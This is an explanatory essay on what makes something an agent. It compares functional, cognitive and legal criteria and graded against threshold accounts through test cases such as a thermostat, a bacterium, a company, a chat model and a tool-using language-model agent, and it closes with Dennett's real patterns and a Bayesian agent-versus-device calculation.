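# What makes something an agent: functional, cognitive and legal criteria, and whether agency comes in degrees

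## The question and the cases used to test the answers

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* gives much the same definition and uses "agency" to mean the exercise of the capacity to act. Biologists, economists, computer scientists and lawyers use the word for their own purposes, and chemists use "agent" for a substance that causes a reaction. Nearly everyone agrees that adult human beings are agents and that stones are not. People disagree about the cases in between: animals, microbes, machines, firms and, lately, programs built on language models, which are systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text.

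### Acting and being moved

A woman raises her arm to vote. Later, someone takes hold of her wrist and lifts the arm for her. The arm travels the same path both times, but she does something only when she votes. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* recounts that Descartes, Hobbes and Hume thought the remainder was the right sort of cause, a desire or an act of will, and that in a modern version of this view the cause is an intention. Others reject the subtraction because they doubt that an action is a movement with something added.

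The arm example involves a human, so it seems natural to look for agency in the human mind, but other examples suggest different distinctions. When fire burns a log, the fire is active and the log is passive, yet ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that fire does not. Knitting a sweater seems different again from anything a cat does. Anyone who asks what an agent is has to decide which of these distinctions to explain, and much of the disagreement about agency starts with that choice.

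Philosophers have mostly started from intentional actions like the knitting. Donald Davidson, whose essays from the 1960s onwards set the terms of the debate, held that only creatures with language have the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires. The cat and the baby both fail that test. A company has no brain in which to hold beliefs, so it fails too unless something else can take the brain's place. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that taking intentional action as the model makes it hard to give a positive account of any simpler kind of action.

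Less demanding criteria for agency also cause problems, since criteria loose enough to include a bacterium may well include a thermostat. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe about the least that could count as agency, a disposition to start one of a fixed set of responses when a stimulus arrives. A single nerve cell has that disposition, and so does a light switch with a motion sensor, but few people would credit either with much agency. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, describes a dilemma about bacteria. Anyone who assumes that agency presupposes cognition must treat them as either mere automata or full-blown thinkers.

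One response to the disagreement is to distinguish several kinds of agency instead of seeking a single definition. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, did this at a symposium in May 2026. He described minimal agency as goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them in the light of reasons. Sebo advised against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. This approach helps with cats and adults, but it helps less with the thermostat, because people can still disagree about what makes behaviour goal-directed and therefore about what has minimal agency.

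### Four questions under one word

The question is difficult partly because "agent" is used in several senses at once. O'Brien points out in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents philosophers discuss are usually also persons or moral agents, and that philosophers tend to focus on the features that make them persons. At least four questions need separate answers.

- Does the thing act at all, or do events merely happen in it and to it?
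- Does it act for reasons, so that one can explain its behaviour by what it wants and what it takes to be true?
- Is it morally responsible, so that praise or blame is in place?
- What standing does it have in law: can it hold rights, owe duties, make a contract or commit an offence?

Cases where the answers differ are easy to find. Someone turns on a light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar outside. On Davidson's account, alerting him is something she did, though she had no reason to do it and did not mean to. A cat acts, perhaps for reasons, but hardly anyone blames it for killing a bird. Harry Frankfurt allowed that many creatures are agents but kept the word "person" for those that care which of their own desires move them. Legal standing depends on other criteria. A company can own a building and sue a tenant without a court first asking whether the company has a mind.

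The legal sense of "agent" causes the most confusion. In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, with legal effect for that principal, as when an estate agent signs a lease for an owner. "Legal representative" is the safer term for this role, which can look like nearly the opposite of agency in the philosophical sense. At the same symposium, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends, whereas an AI agent has its goals assigned from outside. But a legal representative also works towards someone else's ends, and nobody doubts that the estate agent acts. Cossette-Lefebvre could reply that she took the job for ends of her own, such as her commission, and that a program has no equivalent. That reply is partly convincing, but it changes the dispute from where the task came from to whether anything matters to the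 system that performs it.

Writing about AI already mixes the two senses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that an AI agent functionally mirrors the legal concept because its designers intend it to achieve another party's objectives, and adds that the technical definition does not require a legal person. An advocacy group cited in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) uses separate words for the two ideas. "Agenticity", a term it borrowed from OpenAI, is how adaptably a system achieves complex goals with little supervision. "Agentiality" is how far the system has real authority to represent its user, and a system can have a great deal of one quality and none of the other.

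### Kinds of criterion

The proposed tests fall into three families. A functional criterion concerns what roles a system's states play and what the system does, whatever it is made of. For example, one state might track how things are, another might set how they should be, and the gap between them might drive behaviour, whether the parts are neurons or switches. A cognitive criterion concerns how the behaviour comes about, for example through beliefs, intentions, plans or reflection on reasons. Two systems that behave alike can therefore get different verdicts if one worked out the consequences of its choice and the other repeated a response that had worked before. A legal criterion is a rule, in a statute or in court decisions, about who can hold rights and duties and to whom an act is attributed. Legislators can change such a rule by a vote, without discovering anything new about how the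 thing concerned works internally.

Accounts of agency also differ on whether it comes in degrees. On a threshold account, a system is an agent if and only if it meets a fixed set of conditions. On a graded account, systems can be agents to different degrees, in some versions along several dimensions at once. Either account can go with any of the three families, and one proposal can contain both. Bent, for example, sets three minimum requirements for an AI system: a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps, and some record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three then receive ratings on five dimensions. Bent calls the graded quantity "agenticness" and deliberately leaves the term "agency" to philosophers.

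### Six test cases

Definitions of agency are easiest to compare by what they include and exclude. This report compares them mostly through six cases, each chosen because it poses a problem for a different criterion.

A room thermostat senses only temperature, holds one setting and can only switch the heating on or off. If someone opens a window, it will bring the room back to the set temperature, so its behaviour tends towards an outcome. This makes it a harder case than the light switch, which corrects nothing. The thermostat is also simpler than the robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. Chai and Railton are willing to grant that vacuum cleaner some claim to agency.

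A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims towards food. It compares the concentration of food around it with the concentration a moment earlier, and changes direction more often when the concentration falls. It resembles the thermostat in this respect, but it also feeds, repairs and reproduces itself. Functional accounts and accounts that start with living things differ on whether that matters.

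A ten-year-old child plans, bargains, keeps secrets and gives reasons for what she does, so she passes most cognitive tests for agency. Adults still hold her less responsible than other adults. The law treats her as a person with rights, but it generally limits which contracts can bind her, and countries differ on whether a court can try her for a crime.

A company has clear legal standing, but it is an open question whether it does anything beyond what its directors and employees do. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group may consist of agents and also be capable of agency in its own right. A possible example is a board that compromises on a policy no director favoured, though a sceptic will answer that only the directors voted.

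The fifth case is a chat model that cannot search the web or run code, although many chat products now can. A person types a message, such as a question about how to claim back the cost of a business trip, and a language model generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time. Nothing further happens until the person types again. The model then receives the new message together with the conversation so far, so its reply can take account of earlier ones. It can explain how to fill in the expense form but cannot submit it.

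The last case is a language-model agent that works for hours with tools and memory. The language model at its core may be exactly the same, but the equipment around it differs. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, divides this equipment into a harness of instructions and limits, a set of tools such as email or an expense system, and the environment in which everything runs. In its example, a user asks the agent to submit the receipts from the business trip. The agent plans the steps, reads each photograph, extracts the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the system flags a hotel bill as above the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy. With the user's consent, it reads the policy, changes the plan and continues.

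This works as a loop. The model produces text, and if the text requests a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop typically ends when the model answers without calling a tool, delivers a designated final output, or reaches an error or a turn limit. On long jobs, the record becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the agent writes notes to a file and reads them later.

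AI agents sometimes work for hours without stopping, but most runs are far shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. Only about one stretch of work in a thousand passed 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a much longer effort, in which dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days turning the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded once they had a shared graph of theorem statements from which each could pick its next piece of work. A proof checker confirmed the result, but the description of the human guidance as occasional high-level instructions is Anthropic's own.

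The two AI cases belong together because the same trained model can be used in both. If the language-model agent acts and the chat model does not, then the loop, the tools and the memory make the difference, and the agent is the whole system rather than the model alone. A paralysed man who can only answer questions is arguably still an agent, which suggests that lacking tools does not by itself rule out agency. But he keeps wanting and planning between questions, while the chat model computes nothing until the next message arrives.

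### What counts as an "AI agent"

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since at least 1973, and by Bent's account they have never agreed on what it means. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that it might become a "noise term". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that it still has no standard definition, and cite the two best-known laboratories' definitions as evidence. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In a December 2024 post, Anthropic distinguished agents, in which the model directs its own steps, from workflows, in which programmers set the path in advance. A language model that sorts incoming invoices along a fixed path works independently on someone's behalf, so it fits OpenAI's one-sentence definition, though not the fuller conditions in the same OpenAI guide, while under Anthropic's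 distinction it is a workflow.

Anthropic has also used more than one definition. For its February 2026 measurements, it defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. It chose this definition partly because researchers can identify tool use in the company's data. Two months later, *Trustworthy agents in practice* again required that the model direct its own processes, so a model that runs one command exactly as instructed meets the February definition but not the April one.

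The definitions also disagree about whether a chat model is an agent. OpenAI's guide explicitly excludes simple chatbots, and Bent excludes basic ones because they only map an input to an output. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agents more broadly, as compound software systems that include an AI model and take actions within an environment. It gives the example of a "chatbot agent" that can consult a second agent with medical knowledge. A plain chat model can't do that, so it might still fall outside this definition.

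The software developer Simon Willison had long avoided the word "agent", but Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short definition: a large language model (LLM) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". His optimism can be reconciled with Lassiter and Bent's complaint because Willison means only programs built on language models. Definitions of those programs agree on the central case, and the expense-filing agent meets all of them. Lassiter and Bent discuss all of AI, including robots and game-playing systems that involve no language model, and across that wider range the word still covers very different things.

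*Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding definition of "agentic AI" in major treaties, statutes or regulations. The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent" either, an omission that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls deliberate. The Act regulates "AI systems", a category that already allows for "varying levels of autonomy", and a language-model agent falls under it whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

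## Functional criteria: agency as what a system does

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a belief is a belief because of the role it plays. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen has usually seen or heard something that caused the belief, and the belief leads her to the kitchen if she wants tea. A functionalist about agency applies the same idea to agents, so she has no reason to exclude a robot because it is made of circuits, or a committee because it works through minutes and procedures. She still has to say which roles matter, and functional accounts of agency differ on this.

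### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) wanted to ask whether software can do good or evil without first settling whether it has a mind, so they needed a criterion for agency that mentions no mental states. They begin by describing a man called Jan very broadly, as something that starts a change in its surroundings rather than undergoing one. An earthquake fits this description equally well, so they conclude that the description leaves out too much and add three conditions.

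All three concern changes of state. A system's state is the set of values its observed properties have at a given moment, such as a car's speed and whether its engine is running. A rule, which may involve chance, takes the system from one state to the next.

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other, so that a stimulus changes the system's state.
- Autonomy: the system can also change its state without a stimulus, which means that it needs at least two states.
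- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rule by which its state changes.

If *s* is the current state and *i* an input, the next state is *f*(*s*, *i*). Interactivity requires the next state to depend on *i*, and autonomy requires that *s* can change without an input. Adaptability requires that experience replaces *f* with a different rule. "Autonomy" here means much less than it does in everyday speech, since even a ticking clock is autonomous in this sense.

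Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which of its properties one observes. Floridi and Sanders call a chosen set of observable features a "level of abstraction". In his later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi imagines three people discussing what is probably a car. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, a mechanic mentions its replaced engine, and an economist mentions the price of its spare parts. Each describes the same thing correctly at a different level. The length of observation also matters. A rock appears to do nothing in a 30-second video, but a long enough record would show it eroding, and so interacting with its environment.

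### A machine made of matchboxes

The chapter's main example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face. The beads in each box stand for the legal moves, with a different colour for each square. To choose a move, the operator takes the box for the current position and draws a bead at random.

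Menace learns from the result of each game, and after enough games it never loses. After a loss, the operator removes the bead picked from each box used. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same color, and after a win, with four. Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, so that Menace chooses each move half the time. If it picks red, the chance of picking red from that box again falls to one in three after a loss and rises to five in seven after a win.

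Floridi then describes this machine at three levels. Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves that look partly random, so it appears interactive and autonomous. But the observer can't tell from one game whether its way of choosing ever changes, so at this level it isn't adaptive and isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve. Its rule for choosing moves appears to change with experience, so at this level Menace is an agent. A third observer can also see inside the boxes. To her, the number of beads is part of the machine's state, and the instructions for drawing, adding and removing them never change, so at this level Menace isn't adaptive and isn't an agent.

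In the symbols above, the tournament observer sees *f* change, while the third observer includes the beads in *s* and sees *f* stay the same. In the chapter's software example, an email filter that learns its user's preferences is an agent only to someone who cannot read its code.

The chapter may not be consistent on this point. It also says that if a system stores its rules as an observable part of its state, adaptability may follow from the other two conditions. The beads look like such stored rules, so Menace should still count as an agent when they are visible. If seeing the beads did disqualify Menace, a person would also not be an agent to someone who could observe every connection in her brain, because her learning would look like a change of state under fixed physical laws. Floridi can accept that she is not an agent at that level of abstraction, but many readers will think this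 is the wrong level for the question.

### States that represent and states that motivate

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) defines an agent by what its states are for, rather than how they change. It requires three features, which Dai quotes in *Beyond Personhood* (2024). An agent has representational states, which depict how things are, motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to process both so that it intervenes suitably when its surroundings don't match that specification.

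List and Pettit's example is a small robot that moves around a table top and sets fallen cylinders upright. One of its states registers which cylinders are lying down, another specifies that they should stand, and the mismatch sets it moving. If someone knocks over another cylinder, the robot goes to that one as well. It need not learn anything, so it can qualify as an agent on List and Pettit's account while failing Floridi and Sanders's test of adaptability. A system without goals can also meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria but not List and Pettit's. Floridi writes that one could easily add a condition about goals, but he leaves it out so that the analysis can also cover groups and institutions.

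List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that organised groups have the same three features. To the objection that "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend, List replies that social scientists cannot make sense of how certain organisations behave without treating them as agents. Economists, for instance, model a firm as a single decision-maker that maximises profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has the property, and physicists accept gravity on the same grounds.

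The first premise is the easier one to doubt, because a model can be convenient without being indispensable. Perhaps an economist with enough time could explain the firm through its directors alone. A voting problem that List and Pettit have studied shows why this might be harder than it sounds. Three directors agree that they will open a factory only if demand is growing and the loan is affordable. The first believes both. The second believes only that demand is growing, and the third only that the loan is affordable. If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and the factory opens, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Explaining the decision requires the board's procedure as well as the directors' opinions. A sceptic can still say that the procedure is just something the directors follow.

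List's argument excludes many groups. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike act together and share an aim, but List thinks they do so as individual agents rather than as a group agent. An organisation can be an agent despite internal disagreement, as long as its overall behaviour still needs to be explained by treating it as one.

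List extends the account to AI and suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, since people construct organisations too. His examples include driverless cars, drones and financial trading systems. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he argues that we have good reasons to credit many AI systems with beliefs and desires, provided that a belief is a representation of how things are and a desire is a representation of a target or a ranking of outcomes. He also suggests that some weaker systems are best seen as advanced tools, but this distinction is hard to derive from his three conditions. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the room represents where it has been, has a target and moves to reach it. List seems to want a further condition, perhaps some flexibility or independence, but his definition doesn't include one.

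### Functional agency in engineering

AI engineers want a definition for practical reasons, to know what to build and what might go wrong with it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines "functional agency" by three conditions. The system must act towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes so that it continues to do as well or better. Someone else can set the objective, since the definition concerns freedom in choosing means, not ends.

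The second condition is the main addition to the older accounts. The robot on the table needs to register fallen cylinders, but List and Pettit do not say that it must also represent what its arm does to them. Miehling and colleagues grade this ability in three steps taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest is association, which is knowing what tends to occur with what. The next is intervention, which is knowing what would follow if the system did something. The highest is counterfactual reasoning about what would have followed if the system had acted differently. They grade the other two conditions as well, so a system can have more or less functional agency. They rate a self-driving car at the level of intervention because it models how steering affects its position, and they place humans at the top of all three scales.

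### The thermostat, the company and the chat model

The thermostat fails Floridi and Sanders's test. Floridi considers a hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the temperature, and concludes that it is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive. It would become an agent only if it gained autonomy and could regulate its own criteria for operating. Miehling and colleagues also exclude the thermostat, although they list it in their comparison of systems with "varying degrees" of functional agency. A wiring mistake illustrates their reason. If an electrician connected the thermostat to an air conditioner, it would keep turning the air conditioner on when the room was cold, making the room colder.

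The thermostat is harder to exclude under List and Pettit's conditions. Its sensor registers 15 degrees, its dial specifies 20, and it runs the heating until the two match. Requiring these states to combine in a way that makes sense would exclude only a thermostat that responded to a cold room by cooling it further. Laukyte, who also extends the conditions for group agency to artificial agents, requires that an agent can reason rationally and interact intelligently with other agents. Her version excludes the thermostat, but it requires much more than the table-top robot can do. A defender of the simpler conditions can instead accept the thermostat as an agent of the most limited kind, since List already allows that agents differ enormously in sophistication.

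Companies fit all three accounts well. A company deals with customers, makes decisions internally and changes its strategy when the old one fails, so it is an agent by the criteria in Floridi's chapter, at a suitable level of abstraction. It probably also has functional agency in the engineering sense, since it can forecast how a higher price will affect its sales and revise the forecast when it is wrong. None of this depends on legal status. A shell company that owns one building and makes no decisions is a legal person, but it has hardly any states that could play the required roles.

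The chat model is the hardest of the three cases. It takes in messages and produces replies, so it is interactive. It is less clear whether it is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because it does nothing until someone writes to it. But Menace also waits for its opponent, and Floridi calls it autonomous at least partly because its choices look random from outside. A chat model usually picks its words partly at random too, so it would count as autonomous by that standard.

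The model's adaptability raises the same problem as the matchboxes. If a user tells it to stop using technical terms, its later replies become simpler, and its rule for answering seems to the user to have changed. To an engineer, the model's internal settings have not changed, and only its input has grown longer. Unlike Menace, which keeps its beads from one game to the next, the model normally begins a fresh conversation without the earlier instruction.

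Dai shows how a language model could meet List and Pettit's definition of an agent. Its representational states would be its trained settings and the activity that the current text produces in them. The prompt and the later stages of training would supply its motivational states, and it would intervene by generating text. The motivational part is the least certain. One can point to the dial as a thermostat's motivational state, but a prompt is an instruction from outside, and it is unclear whether anything in the model then plays the role of a goal and drives its output towards a result. The expense-filing agent fits better, because it compares the task with what it has done so far and acts on the difference. Dai thinks that meeting the definition settles little. She argues that AI systems, even if they qualify as agents in this sense, lack the control over outcomes that moral responsibility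 requires.

Miehling and colleagues give language models a middling rating. The models keep track of the conversation and adapt to it, but represent only associations between prompts and responses. They support their doubts about the models' causal reasoning partly with studies from 2023, so newer models may deserve a higher rating.

### Do functional criteria admit too much?

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier argues that Floridi and Sanders's account makes the word "agent" nearly useless. If anything that changes its environment is an agent, then both people and earthquakes qualify, and we might as well call them causes or forces. But van Lier quotes only the first description of Jan, which Floridi and Sanders reject for this same reason. An earthquake fails their third condition because it does not learn from its effects.

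Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, gives a better counterexample, because it uses the full criteria. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus fetches food, the arm's own nerves control where it bends, without instructions from the brain, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, but that the agent is the octopus, because we can make sense of what the arm does only by referring to the whole animal. He thinks the same holds for AI systems, whose behaviour makes sense only in relation to their users or the wider social arrangements around them.

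One could question how adaptive the arm is, since the octopus stores what it learns about objects in its central brain. A more general reply is that part of an agent can itself be an agent. A director is part of a company, and her votes make sense only in relation to the company, but she still acts. Figà-Talamanca could answer that the director also has a life outside the company, while the arm has no purposes apart from the animal's. This seems right about the arm, but less clearly right about an AI agent that one company trains and thousands of unrelated customers use, because no single larger system has purposes that the agent's behaviour always serves.

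Functionalists can exclude unwanted agents by adding conditions, as the engineering definition does by requiring a model of outcomes. Philosophers who start from living things add a different kind of condition, which is that an agent must itself maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings. This would exclude the thermostat and the severed arm, but also every current AI system, and a functionalist will ask why maintaining a boundary matters for action.

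### Does the observer decide?

The other main objection is that functional criteria make agency depend on who is looking. Whether Menace appears to be an agent depends on whether its boxes are open. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses this point against Floridi and Sanders by contrasting the user's view of a program with the designer's. The designer can see that a fixed table determines everything the program does. The paper concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) goes further and denies that there are any natural levels of abstraction.

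Floridi replies in his chapter that an analysis can still be wrong even if we accept several levels. People who use the same level can compare their analyses and find that one is mistaken. They can also rank different levels by how informative and coherent they are and how well they fit the evidence. This reply is convincing for many practical purposes. Someone who plays against Menace every day predicts it better by treating it as a learner, while someone who wants to repair it should look at the beads. But the ranking depends on what one wants to know, so it doesn't give a single answer to whether Menace is an agent. Floridi would probably say that there is no such answer. This is a problem for those who want to use agency to decide who is accountable, because the designer and the user may each prefer the level that suits them.

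List faces a version of the same charge, because he uses Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Dennett's test excludes volcanoes and the solar system, since physics explains them better, but it may still seem to make agency depend on the observer. List answers that the success of such explanations can be evidence of agency without being what makes something an agent. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but holding it is not what makes them able to. This reply makes agency a fact about the system, though it also means that the evidence can mislead. It works best if we can say independently what that fact is, which for List means finding states that really represent and motivate.

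### Agency without intelligence

In 2023 Floridi applied his approach to ChatGPT and similar systems. He argued that their makers have decoupled acting successfully "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything" (quoted by van Lier). He regards this as a new form of agency rather than intelligence. The idea has its roots in his earlier chapter, which describes two hospital carers, one human and one artificial. Both respond to patients, make their own decisions and learn from experience. One kills a patient and the other cures her. An observer who sees only their behaviour can't tell which is the machine, and Floridi counts both as sources of moral good or evil. He treats their responsibility for what they did as a separate matter that does involve mental states.

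Van Lier disagrees on two grounds. First, she argues that a language model does not produce meaningful text alone. A person has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it, and that takes understanding. On her view, the agent is therefore a collaboration between the model and its user, with the user in charge, and this larger agent does have intelligence. Second, she argues that it is still an open question whether the models are agents at all. She proposes a narrower definition, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". Its behaviour follows stable patterns that come from its nature, history and surroundings, but it can always depart from them.

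The argument from collaboration fitted the chat models of 2023 better than it fits agents that work for hours and test their own results. In the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, a proof checker judged the result, although people still guided the work. Even for chat models, van Lier grants that the system can generate text without understanding it. Floridi could reply that this concession is enough for his view, since a person's guidance doesn't show that the model contributes nothing of its own. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the agent is the model or the model together with its user.

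Her narrower definition challenges functional accounts more directly. Its criterion is whether a system settles what it does, and she leaves open whether language models meet it. She asks, among other things, whether a model can choose not to respond. Chat models often decline requests, but they do so by writing a refusal, which is still a response.

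## Measuring goal pursuit from behaviour

List takes the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system has goals, but thinks that whether it has them is a further fact. Daniel Dennett, who devised the stance, saw no need for this further fact. He held that a system has goals if attributing them predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions do, so we can test for goals by observing behaviour, without first finding anything in the system that represents them.

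If a woman sees a brick flying at her head and doesn't want it to hit her, anyone can predict that she will duck. To predict the same movement from physics, we would have to trace the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from her eye to her muscles, which nobody can do in practice. Knowing how something is designed can also let us predict its behaviour without attributing goals to it. We expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone built it to ring at the hour we set, and adding that the clock wants to wake us doesn't improve the prediction.

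### Why Dennett calls the patterns real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replied to the concern that goals may be only useful fictions if we attribute them because they make prediction easier. He used six printed pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, to form five black bars. The program also added random errors, few in some pictures and so many in one that the bars disappear.

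Sending one of these pictures exactly by listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits. If the picture has few errors, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In the worst picture, the list of exceptions takes at least as many bits as the rule saves, so the bars are no longer a real pattern in it.

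His second example, which is closer to goal pursuit, is a chess-playing computer that could in principle be built in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off, and a single rule about a cell's eight neighbours determines whether it will be on at the next step. An observer could predict the computer perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. She could also work out White's best move and predict that the cells will form the arrangement that represents it. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

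Dennett calls his position "mild realism". It lies between the views of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, and Richard Rorty, who thought the pattern we see in behaviour exists only in the observer's interpretation. Many people dislike one implication of Dennett's view, which is that if two different lists of goals both predict a person well, there may be no fact about which list is hers. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a picture. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of the patterns real.

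The thermostat is a problem here too, since "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour well. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that we may speak of wants and thoughts only where they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, and suggests that this condition would exclude thermostats. A cat may reach a bird by climbing, crawling or waiting, and only its aim connects these behaviours. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the same switch closes for the same reason every time.

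### Describing an agent and describing a device

Dennett's idea can be turned into a calculation if each description of a system assigns a probability to its behaviour. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* traces the mathematical connection between short descriptions and Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this method to compare two kinds of hypothesis. A "device" hypothesis directly specifies what the system does in response to each input, while an "agent" hypothesis specifies what the system is trying to achieve, from which we work out what it would do.

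Suppose that *M*<sub>a</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and *M*<sub>d</sub> its probability if the system is a device. Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds on the two, so Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_a}{M_a+M_d}$$

*M*<sub>a</sub> is a weighted average over the possible goals, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is one over the possible mechanical rules. In one version, a description's weight halves with every additional bit needed to write it down, so simpler descriptions start with more weight. The modelled agents can also make mistakes, because a system that usually, but not always, takes the best step towards a goal may still be pursuing it.

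Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three examples from Dennett. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so a physical explanation is better. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a neural network from AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game go. The network only maps positions to moves, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short, so a system that only reacts can still count as an agent on this test.

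### Ten moves on a grid

In an invented example, a small robot makes ten moves on a square grid, each up, down, left or right. The grid has eight coloured posts, and the observer thinks each is equally likely to be the goal, so each has a weight of 1/8. All ten moves lead towards the red post. Allowing for mistakes, each move has a probability of 0.9 if the robot is heading there, compared with 0.25 if it is moving at random.

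The goal hypothesis therefore scores 1/8 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.0436, and random movement scores 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or slightly less than one in a million. The ratio is about 45,700 to 1 in favour of the goal. (The other seven posts would add a little to the goal's side, which the calculation leaves out.)

Now the observer thinks of a mechanical rule, perhaps "go straight to a wall, then turn right". The rule is more complicated to state than the choice of a post, so she gives it a weight of 1/64, but it predicts each of the ten moves with probability 0.95. Its score is 1/64 × 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.0094, and the odds in favour of the goal fall to about 4.7 to 1.

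| Description | Prior weight | Probability of each move | Score for all ten moves | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 1 | 0.25 | 0.00000095 | 20.0 |
| Heading for the red post | 1/8 | 0.90 | 0.0436 | 4.5 |
| Mechanical rule | 1/64 | 0.95 | 0.0094 | 6.7 |

The last column shows the link with Dennett's pictures. Picking out one of eight posts takes three bits, and picking out a rule with a weight of 1/64 takes six. The remaining bits in each total record the moves, and this takes fewer bits if the description predicts the moves well. The goal gives the shortest description, but it is only about two bits shorter than the description based on the rule.

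The robot behaved identically in both comparisons, but the probability that it has a goal fell from almost certain to about 82 per cent when the goal was compared with a better rival. More moves that fit both descriptions would favour the rule, whose greater accuracy would outweigh its complexity after 39 moves. A single move for which the two predictions differ would be much more informative. If the robot leaves the wall to go round an obstacle towards the red post, that move has a probability of only about 0.017 under the rule, and the odds that the robot has a goal rise 54-fold.

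Orseau and colleagues ran a fuller version on a computer. They steered a triangle around a grid with walls and four balloons, then compared how well its movements were explained by four possible goals and by a large family of rules based on its last move and whatever was in front of it. The test classified running in circles as the behaviour of a device. It classified going straight to a balloon as agency, by odds of more than 900 to 1. A clumsy 66-step journey to a balloon 36 steps away also counted as agency, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

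One trajectory went almost all the way to one balloon and then turned towards another. The method identified an agent when it allowed for changes of goal, but the device hypothesis fitted better when it assumed a single fixed goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that their results are relative to the observer in this way, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

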